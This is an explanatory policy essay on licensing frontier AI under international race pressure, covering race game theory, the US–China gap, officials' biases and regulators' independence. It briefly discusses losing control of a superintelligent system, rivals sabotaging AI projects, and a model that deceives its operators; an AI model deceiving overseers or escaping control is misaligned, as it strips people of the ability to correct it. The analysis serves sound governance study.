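Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. The rival would have no reason to attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but enormous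 data centres are hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the promised safety buffer.

A system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous system to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman added that it could give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a country that kept control would have given a few people enough power to overturn its democracy.

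Some researchers have concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x expects 10x from restraint and 1 + x from racing, so it should hold back if x is above 1/9, or about 11%. In this example, even quite weak verification that the rival is holding back would be enough to justify restraint.

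The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a government thought that racing alone was worth 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it thought the value was over 10, it would race whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman justify the low number by the dangers of war and loss of control, which officials in a hurry may not believe in. They also concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Most of the models that a licensing authority reviews will be general-purpose products with both kinds of use.

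Another of their examples shows how easily a national decision can differ from a neutral one. In this example, the United States could build a superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. American officials consider a Chinese lead as bad as a catastrophe, so they compare 10% with 20% and go ahead. A neutral decider would multiply the 20% by the chance that the Chinese project would end in catastrophe. Leaving benefits aside, it would approve the American project only if that chance was above 50%.

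In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the United States should compete in AI but not seek a monopoly. They warned that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, but they expected rivals to intervene first. A country that tries to dominate the world through AI threatens the others whether it keeps control of its system or loses it. Its rivals can respond by bribing insiders, hacking the training process, cutting off power or, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects such sabotage, none gains by trying to dominate.

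Sabotage would lower q for the most dangerous projects, so a regulator could refuse them with less fear that a foreign project would replace them. But states can only deter projects they can detect. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argued that the standoff requires security that can stop terrorists but not rival governments. They also rated the risk of war in this scenario as high. A government might attack an ordinary commercial model that it mistook for a bid for dominance, and safety tests would not detect this danger of approval.

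### What models of a race predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how much safety n teams give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

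A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its chance of succeeding. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth the danger as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so s can be at most Δ/e. When e = 1, a margin of 0.3 limits the leader to a safety level of 0.3, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a margin of 1 lets it take every precaution.

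If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
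|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, so does more information about where the teams stand. A team that doesn't know its own position gains little on average by cutting precautions, but a leader who can see a rival just behind has a strong reason to cut them. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's position, including their own. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, knowing everyone's position is safer than knowing only one's own.

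These figures are averages over large and small leads. A team that discovers it is far ahead acts more safely. An American regulator could be stricter after learning that China was two years behind, but would feel pressure to approve after learning that the gap was three weeks. A false report that the race was close would create the same pressure, and governments have misjudged rivals before.

Enmity (e) in this model corresponds to national advantage in a licensing decision. At e = 0 every team chooses complete safety, so two neutral regulators would not race each other. But the model simplifies a lot. In it, there is one winner and one chance to win, and everyone knows exactly how dangerous each choice is. Real developers release many AI models, and the team in second place usually releases its own a few months later.

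In this model, a team can consider a rival's victory no worse than a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Two states each choose whether to pause or race to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other.

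In another of the model's cases, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing, because the leader is far enough ahead to have a good chance of winning anyway and fears a catastrophe more than defeat. So refusing a license can serve a country's own interests even when its rival will not stop. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on the danger they perceive, so a government that considers the fears overblown would still race.

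### How long is the lead, and how could a regulator use it?

The latest estimates put China months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared freely downloadable models with the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable model on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

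The size of the American lead depends on the test. In June, Axios reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, well before Epoch AI found a gap of half a year. Raschka and Epoch AI compared only models that people outside the developer can use, so the true lead is longer if American developers keep stronger models for internal use than Chinese developers do.

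Even if the lead is short, China may not release everything it can build. Chinese developers have released many capable models openly, so q is probably high for an ordinary frontier model, but it may be much lower for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race towards superintelligence, and they feared that an American sprint could provoke China into racing too. However, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

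The risk r is equally hard to judge. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards cheaply. That makes an open Chinese release riskier than a closed American one of the same ability. But a Chinese model released today is probably less capable than the American model under review, and defenders have had a few months to prepare for what the Chinese model can do.

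A three-month lead gives a regulator time to delay a release. A four-week review uses about a third of that lead, or about a seventh of a lead of six and a half months. Even these fractions overstate the loss, because the developer can train its next model during the review. The public gets each model four weeks later, but the developer's research does not fall behind. If the developer had to stop all work during each review, six reviews a year would take 24 weeks, nearly all of a six-month lead.

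Four weeks is long enough to repeat a disputed test, fix a specific weakness, or give people who defend hospitals and power grids early access to the model, but far too short to solve the general problem of controlling systems more capable than people. If research sped up tenfold, a possibility Hendrycks and colleagues considered, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and a four-week delay would lose nine months of it.

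The displacement argument is much weaker against a delay than against a permanent refusal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival releases a comparable model during a four-week review, and r is again 4%. Even if immediate approval were certain to stop that release, it would prevent only a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2% in the original example. A regulator who suspects that a model's own risk of catastrophe is above 0.2% should keep testing it.

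## What do governments stand to gain, and do they judge the risks too favourably?

The approval thresholds depend on numbers that officials supply themselves, especially A, the value they place on a lead over rivals, and p, the risk they think a release carries. A government might approve a dangerous model because it misjudges the danger or because it wants something from the release. Better tests can correct a misjudgment, but they help much less when the government wants the release, because it can read the results correctly and approve the model anyway.

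National advantage is one interest a government may have in an AI system's release. It may also have a private stake, meaning a benefit that goes to the government or its officials rather than to the world at large.

### The government as a customer

The American government is eager to use frontier models itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that security staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, and the Pentagon's AI memorandum in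 January had a similar emphasis.

Trump also wanted control over the suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can switch off a model that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Some of these customers also help review the models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Security Agency and the Defense Department are among the bodies developing the classified benchmarks and the framework for access before release. Officials at both agencies must therefore look for dangers in new models and also get them into service quickly.

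This stake is well documented, but it doesn't clearly favour public release, because the armed forces can use a model that hasn't been released to the public. Delaying a public release closes the gap between the models soldiers can use and those the public can use as well as faster purchasing does. A security agency may even prefer to keep a powerful hacking tool to itself. The pressure to release is indirect, because developers fund their next models partly from sales. A government that kept refusing releases might later have weaker models to buy, or have to fund the research itself.

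As a customer, a government also has reasons to be careful. Trump's memorandum requires testing and says models must be reliable and controllable, which should count against a model that deceives its operators. But a model that follows a soldier's instructions perfectly can still help a terrorist design a pathogen, and the armed forces' tests don't have to check for that.

### Growth, chip exports and company shares

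Economic growth is a larger stake and harder to classify. If a model makes workers more productive, a neutral decider also counts that gain as part of B. It biases the government's decision only if officials count it twice or give it extra weight. The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in taxes, so a release that added $100 billion to American output would bring it about $17 billion. If officials counted that tax revenue on top of the growth, the national threshold from the earlier example would rise slightly, from 1 in 12,700 to about 1 in 10,900.

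Timing probably matters more than tax. A government with two years left in office would get the credit for an immediate boom but face only a fifth of a risk spread evenly over ten years, leaving the rest to its successors. This would bias a regulator even without a foreign rival.

The government has also earned money from AI chips. In August 2025 it asked Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 chip in China, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Caixin Global's *US to Allow Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China With 25% Cut* (2025) reported that in December Trump agreed to exports of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. This charge became a tariff, and Nvidia had to send the Taiwan-made chips through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect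 it, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The money was slow to arrive. An American official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips in the quarter to October 25. A 25% tariff on the full amount would be $600 million. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

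Revenue of $600 million would hardly affect the decision on a frontier model. Adding it to the value of a $100 billion release moves the threshold from 1 in 12,700 to about 1 in 12,600. The revenue also depends on chip sales to China, so approving an American model wouldn't increase it.

The chip deal is more useful as evidence of how a government behaves when it profits from a security licence. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports a view from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the 25% charge might make officials more willing to grant licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. This fits the CNAS view but doesn't confirm it, because Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied for the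 sales for months, and Trump announced them after a summit with the Chinese president.

The deal also counts against the idea that the American government values its lead almost without limit. If it did, it would be unlikely to sell its main rival the means to train better models, unless it believed that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips protected the lead.

Owning shares in an AI developer could give a government a more direct stake in licensing decisions. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but Intel's value depends on demand for chips in general and only slightly on whether a particular model gets a licence. If a government owned 10% of a frontier developer, and its refusal to license a model cut the company's value by $200 billion, the government would lose $20 billion.

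### Officials' careers and investments

The evidence is thinnest for officials' personal interests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warned that a president could restrict one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one "in which he or his family has invested". It raised this as a hypothetical and gave no evidence of such holdings. Such favouritism could also lead a president to block a safe model as easily as to approve a dangerous one.

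Careers create a subtler conflict of interest. NSPM-11 ordered the government to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or may want a job there. The government needs their expertise, but recruiting them is likely to bring in this conflict of interest.

Personal financial stakes can be dangerous even when they are tiny by national standards. Suppose an official owns $1 million of a developer's shares and expects approval to raise their value by 10%, a gain of $100,000. Suppose also that the official values their own life at $7 million and, as before, that a catastrophe gives each person a 5/9 chance of dying. An entirely selfish official would then accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 2.6%. If the official valued the lives of three family members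 as much as their own, the limit would still be about 0.6%, or 1 in 156, compared with the national threshold of 1 in 12,700.

Few officials are that selfish, and disclosure rules and bans on shareholding exist to remove such stakes. But the comparison shows why a conflict of interest is worth removing even when the sum looks trivial next to the public benefit. An official that selfish would weigh their private gain only against their private loss, and ignore the effects on the other 330 million Americans.

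### Do leaders overrate their prospects?

A government with no private stake could still misjudge the risks. In *Hawkish Biases*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2009) reviewed the known biases in human judgment and found that nearly all favoured hawkish decisions in a conflict. They used "hawkish" to mean more suspicious, more aggressive and less willing to compromise than an objective observer would think appropriate.

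Some biases make people too optimistic about themselves. In one study, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when about a third of small businesses succeed. People also exaggerate how much control they have. In a competition, each side tends to think the result depends mainly on its own efforts.

Another bias affects how people explain a rival's behaviour. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers believed. They tended to think the writers meant what they wrote, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. Kahneman and Renshon argued that leaders make the same mistake about other countries. They attribute a hostile act to the rival's character and overlook the pressure the rival was under, including pressure from the leaders' own countries. If China sped up its AI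 programme in response to an American release, American officials might see only proof that China had always intended to race.

In 2006, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues used a war game to test whether overconfidence is linked to aggression. Before playing, participants from the Cambridge, Massachusetts, area ranked themselves against the other players. Each then ran a fictional country for six rounds, dividing its wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash, and choosing whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players could win a bonus, and no single strategy was best. Most overestimated how well they would do, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. The link was statistically significant only for men.

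Experience may not eliminate such overconfidence. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson and colleagues used a computer model of conflict between states to show that overconfidence can be an advantage, because an overconfident state may seize opportunities that one that judged its chances more accurately would pass up. That can help a state in a contest over territory, but it would not protect anyone from an engineered disease.

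These biases can affect licensing decisions in opposite ways. Optimism about a country's own developers lowers its estimate of p, which favours approval. Exaggerating a rival's hostility also favours approval, by raising A. But overestimating the country's lead can favour caution, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. The psychological evidence therefore predicts careless judgments about safety more clearly than it predicts too many approvals.

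Kahneman and Renshon offered their account as a set of hypotheses. Most of the underlying experiments had nothing to do with war, and nobody can prove that a bias caused any particular decision. Kahneman and Renshon also noted that suspicion is sometimes correct, as it would have been about Hitler in the 1930s. After they first published the idea in 2007, a critic in American Heritage doubted that political scientists' data on past conflicts could settle the matter.

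The later paper *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

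About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They knew something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. A two-minute explanation of this bias improved the average score significantly, but the officials who received it still did worse than someone who always answered 50%.

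Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Some saw a statement such as "ISIS has killed more civilians than Boko Haram", while others saw the reverse. The average probabilities they gave for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. Officials might therefore be more likely to approve a model if they are asked to estimate the chance that it is safe than if they are asked to estimate the chance that it is dangerous.

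The surveys measured quick intuitions, and careful analysis may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found them systematically underconfident. We can also learn little from the surveys about very small probabilities. Someone who says 10% when the true figure is 32% is wrong by a factor of about three, but nobody knows how wrong the same person would be about a risk of 1 in 10,000.

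### The missile gap and the German bomb

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union had successfully tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. A CIA (1959) record includes a forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs, probably in 1962 and possibly as early as 1961.

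The forecasts for 1960 in this table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A declassified CIA briefing from 1961 gives the first three figures for that year, and Weapons and Warfare gives the September estimate.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 2 |
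| CIA | Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 2 |
| CIA | Early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| Air Force | By spring 1961 | Mid-1961 | 200 | 4 at most |
| CIA | Spring 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 at most |
| Army and Navy | By spring 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 | 4 at most |
| Agencies jointly | September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 |

The true figure of four comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, also puts the number of launchers the Soviet Union deployed for its first type of ICBM at four. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

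Self-interest explains part of the error. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest figures. Democrats used the gap against a Republican administration in the 1960 election, and John F. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's numbers even after officials had given him lower ones. But the Army and Navy's figure for mid-1961 was also more than twelve times too high, although they had much less reason to exaggerate a threat that would bring the Air Force more money.

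In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird list other reasons the agencies overestimated: Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and deliberate deception. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the real number mattered less than what the Americans believed.

Until 1960 the forecasts also showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and many people took that as the number it would build. A licensing authority could make the same mistake about China. In the displacement example, q, the chance that a rival releases a comparable model after a refusal, was 50%. If officials treated a release that China could make as one it was certain to make, they would set q at 100%, which would raise the neutral threshold with certain displacement from 2.05% to 4%.

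Spy planes and satellites took about four years to correct the estimates. By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. A regulator working with a lead of a few months would have to decide long before it could discover such a mistake.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, also began with fear of a rival. Scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about German work on uranium. The fear was reasonable given the evidence at the time. But in June 1942 Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war and kept the German project small. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months later.

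In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up. The government continued the work after correcting its error about Germany because by then it had other reasons to want the bomb, including the war with Japan.

### Mistakes in the other direction, and the fear of blame

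Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably would by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. A licensing authority that made this mistake would set q too low, and might refuse a release that would have prevented a more dangerous one abroad.

The missile gap therefore doesn't prove that governments always exaggerate, and it is famous partly because the error was so large. A fair test would take many past forecasts of rivals' technology, including the unremarkable ones that turned out to be right, and compare them with what happened.

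Officials have a personal reason for caution too, because the public can see a disaster but rarely sees the benefits lost when an official refuses approval. Drug regulation is the usual example. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Patients who die waiting for a good drug may never know that the delay killed them, and nobody holds a reviewer responsible.

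The same fear could make an AI licensing authority stricter than a neutral decision-maker. Suppose an official expects 100 units of blame if an approved model causes a disaster, but only 0.1 units from companies complaining about a refusal. The official will approve a model only if the risk of disaster is below 0.1%, however large the benefits to everyone else. Even an administration in a hurry to adopt AI can restrict it. One week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

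A race weakens this protection because falling behind a rival is also a visible failure. Kelsey did not have to worry about being blamed for that when she reviewed a sedative. If the official thinks that refusal carries a 20% chance of letting China take the lead, and that the blame for this would be 10, the expected blame for refusing rises from 0.1 to 2.1. The official would then accept a risk of up to 2.1%. These numbers are invented, but the change is plausible.

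Fear of blame does most to make officials cautious about medium-sized disasters with a clear cause. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals a week after a model's release could end the careers of the officials who approved the release. If the harm came years later, or through several models at once, they could deny responsibility. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave few survivors to hold anyone responsible.

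### Random errors and shared ones

Giving the decision to one authority avoids the unilateralist's curse among a country's developers, so it does not make random error worse. The authority can also reduce its own random error by averaging the judgments of several independent reviewers, but averaging does not remove a bias they all share.

The earlier harmful release has a true value of −1, and each reviewer's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The authority now averages these estimates and approves the release if the average is above zero. The standard deviation of the average falls to 0.5 with four reviewers and 0.25 with sixteen. The table gives the chance of wrongful approval.

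| Bias shared by all reviewers | One reviewer | Four reviewers | Sixteen reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| +0.5 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1.5 | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Adding reviewers helps if their shared bias is smaller than the harm. If the bias is larger, adding reviewers makes a wrongful approval more likely, because it removes the chance errors that would sometimes have led to a refusal. It also makes the mistaken conclusion look more reliable, because the experts will seem to agree.

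Averaging the US agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 would not have corrected their error. The average of the Army and Navy, CIA and Air Force figures, using the middle of the CIA's range, was about 108 missiles, at least 27 times the true number. A licensing authority that consulted three agencies about Chinese AI could make a similar error if all three relied on the same intelligence.

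## By what routes does security pressure reach a regulator, and what can block each one?

If a licensing authority has to approve every frontier model, officials who want a particular release need it to agree. They can write its legal test to suit them, choose the authority's leaders, give it secret evidence it cannot check, or rely on courts to defer to its decisions.

### The legal test and its exceptions

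Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator may not license a reactor if it thinks the licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The applicant must satisfy both conditions, so a reactor's military value cannot make up for a lack of safety. In 1968 a federal appeals court agreed with the regulator that the security condition was mainly about keeping nuclear materials and secrets out of hostile hands, and that it did not require a Florida power company to design reactors that could survive an attack from Cuba.

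An AI law written this way would stop the value a government places on its lead over rivals (A) from raising the approval threshold, but a law that told the authority to balance safety against security would let A raise it.

Legislators can also exempt some activities from the law. The Atomic Energy Act requires no licence for reactors that the president authorises the armed forces to build, such as those in submarines. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion is fairly narrow, because the Act still covers a model that a developer sells to both an army and the public. But a security agency's internal use of a model can fall outside the Act, even though a military model that escapes its operators' control is as dangerous as a civilian one.

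A national-security waiver is a legal power to exempt an activity from ordinary safety rules for national security. The US Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a power plant or factory from limits on toxic pollution for up to two years if the technology to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. The president decides whether those conditions are met and can renew the exemption for two years at a time. In April 2025 Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from a 2024 standard, although the EPA had concluded a year earlier that most coal plants already met it.

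The Endangered Species Act goes further by letting the Secretary of Defense force an exemption. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, and the Act made no allowance for cost. Congress then created a committee that can grant exemptions, and the committee must grant one whenever the Secretary finds it necessary for national security. The official with the strongest interest in the exemption therefore also decides whether it is needed. A similar clause in an AI law would let the Pentagon overrule the licensing authority on any model.

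Presidents have also openly overruled a safety-minded regulator. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to license shipments of uranium fuel to India, which had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 and would not open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. President Jimmy Carter overrode the refusal a month later. The law allowed this if a refusal would seriously harm American efforts against nuclear proliferation or jeopardise the common defence and security, but it also gave Congress 60 days to stop the shipments. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop them, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them go ahead.

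Congress can no longer cancel executive decisions by its own vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down laws that let it do so without sending the president a bill to sign or veto. The Center for American Progress has proposed letting Congress override government restrictions on AI models. Overriding a restriction or a waiver would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so it would be a weak check on a president who had just made the decision.

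An expiry date is the other common safeguard, but it protects less in AI than in air pollution. When a coal plant's exemption ends, the plant has to meet the standard or close. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise switch it off when a waiver ends. But if the waiver allowed the developer to publish the model's weights, the release is permanent because people will keep their copies.

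### Who runs the regulator, and under what rules

Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), is the clearest recent example of a president bringing a safety regulator into line with security goals. A 1974 law created the commission and took reactor licensing away from the agency that also built nuclear weapons. In the order, signed on May 23, 2025, Trump accused the commission of protecting Americans from remote risks without regard for the "geopolitical costs" of its caution, and described nuclear power as a way to reduce dependence on rivals and to run AI data centres.

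The order bears on nearly every part of a licensing decision.

| Instruction to the commission | Likely effect on a decision |
|---|---|
| Consider benefits to economic and national security as well as safety | Adds national advantage to the benefits |
| Reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation does some harm | Can lower the estimated loss |
| Decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and on extending an old one's life within a year | Leaves less time to find a fault |
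| For designs that the defence or energy departments have tested, review only the new risks | Relies on safety findings from departments that may want the reactor |
| Cut the independent safety committee to the legal minimum | Removes some outside checking |

The change to radiation rules could matter as much as the explicit mention of security. Suppose a million people each receive one extra millisievert, about a third of the natural dose an average American gets in a year. The usual estimate, a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, predicts 50 deaths. A rule that treats such small doses as harmless predicts none, even though the reactor is the same. Scientists disagree about low doses, so revising the assumption may be legitimate. But an AI authority would have far weaker evidence about the risks it regulates, and a president could change its methods just as easily.

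Trump had some grounds for complaint. According to the order, only two of the reactors the commission had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Congress had told the commission in 2024 not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily, and a neutral decider would also count cleaner air as a benefit. But a neutral decider would leave out the instruction to consider national security, at least where it means an advantage over other countries.

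In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported that Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020 and that his term ran until 2029. The dismissal email gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired since the commission began work in 1975.

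The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The same wording protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's protection 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

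The ruling concerned only the FTC, and the justices left open whether bodies such as the Federal Reserve might be different. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, said in the same article that the commissioners who regulate energy markets had resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, but she strongly doubted that they would do so again.

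Roberts's argument about accountability is serious, because an official whom nobody can remove may serve an industry or a few members of Congress instead of the public. But American voters are a small share of the people a dangerous AI model would put at risk. Making a regulator more accountable to those voters does nothing for everyone else, and may push its threshold closer to the national one.

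The NRC has since begun to carry out the order. In October 2026 it issued a final rule that lets its reviews build on reactor authorisations by the energy and war departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported that applicants must still meet the commission's own requirements and identify any difference between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. These requirements leave the commission more room to judge for itself than Trump's original instruction suggested.

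In November the commission narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Trump wanted all the proposals for a broader rewrite out by February 2026, but the commission was still unveiling them that September, when Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight. Nobody will be able to tell for years whether reactors have become less safe, because most of the new designs do not exist yet.

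### Can a separate agency resist?

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological competition, proposed a separate AI security agency in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, the executive could not easily cut its funding, and rules would bar people from moving straight between the agency and the industry. It would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The commerce secretary can replace CAISI's head at will.

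The Slaughter ruling, issued less than a month before Rasser published the proposal, makes fixed terms much less useful, because a president can probably fire the head of a licensing agency before the term ends. The dismissal would still be public and the Senate may have to confirm a successor, but those obstacles did not prevent Hanson's dismissal.

Congress might be able to protect the people who test AI models from being fired by the president, even if it can't protect those who license them. The justices noted that the rule letting presidents remove an agency's leaders need not apply to an agency with no executive power. An agency that only tested models and published the results might qualify, while a separate official, whom the president could fire, issued the licences. That official could still approve a model that failed its tests, but would have to contradict a published finding.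 No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI.

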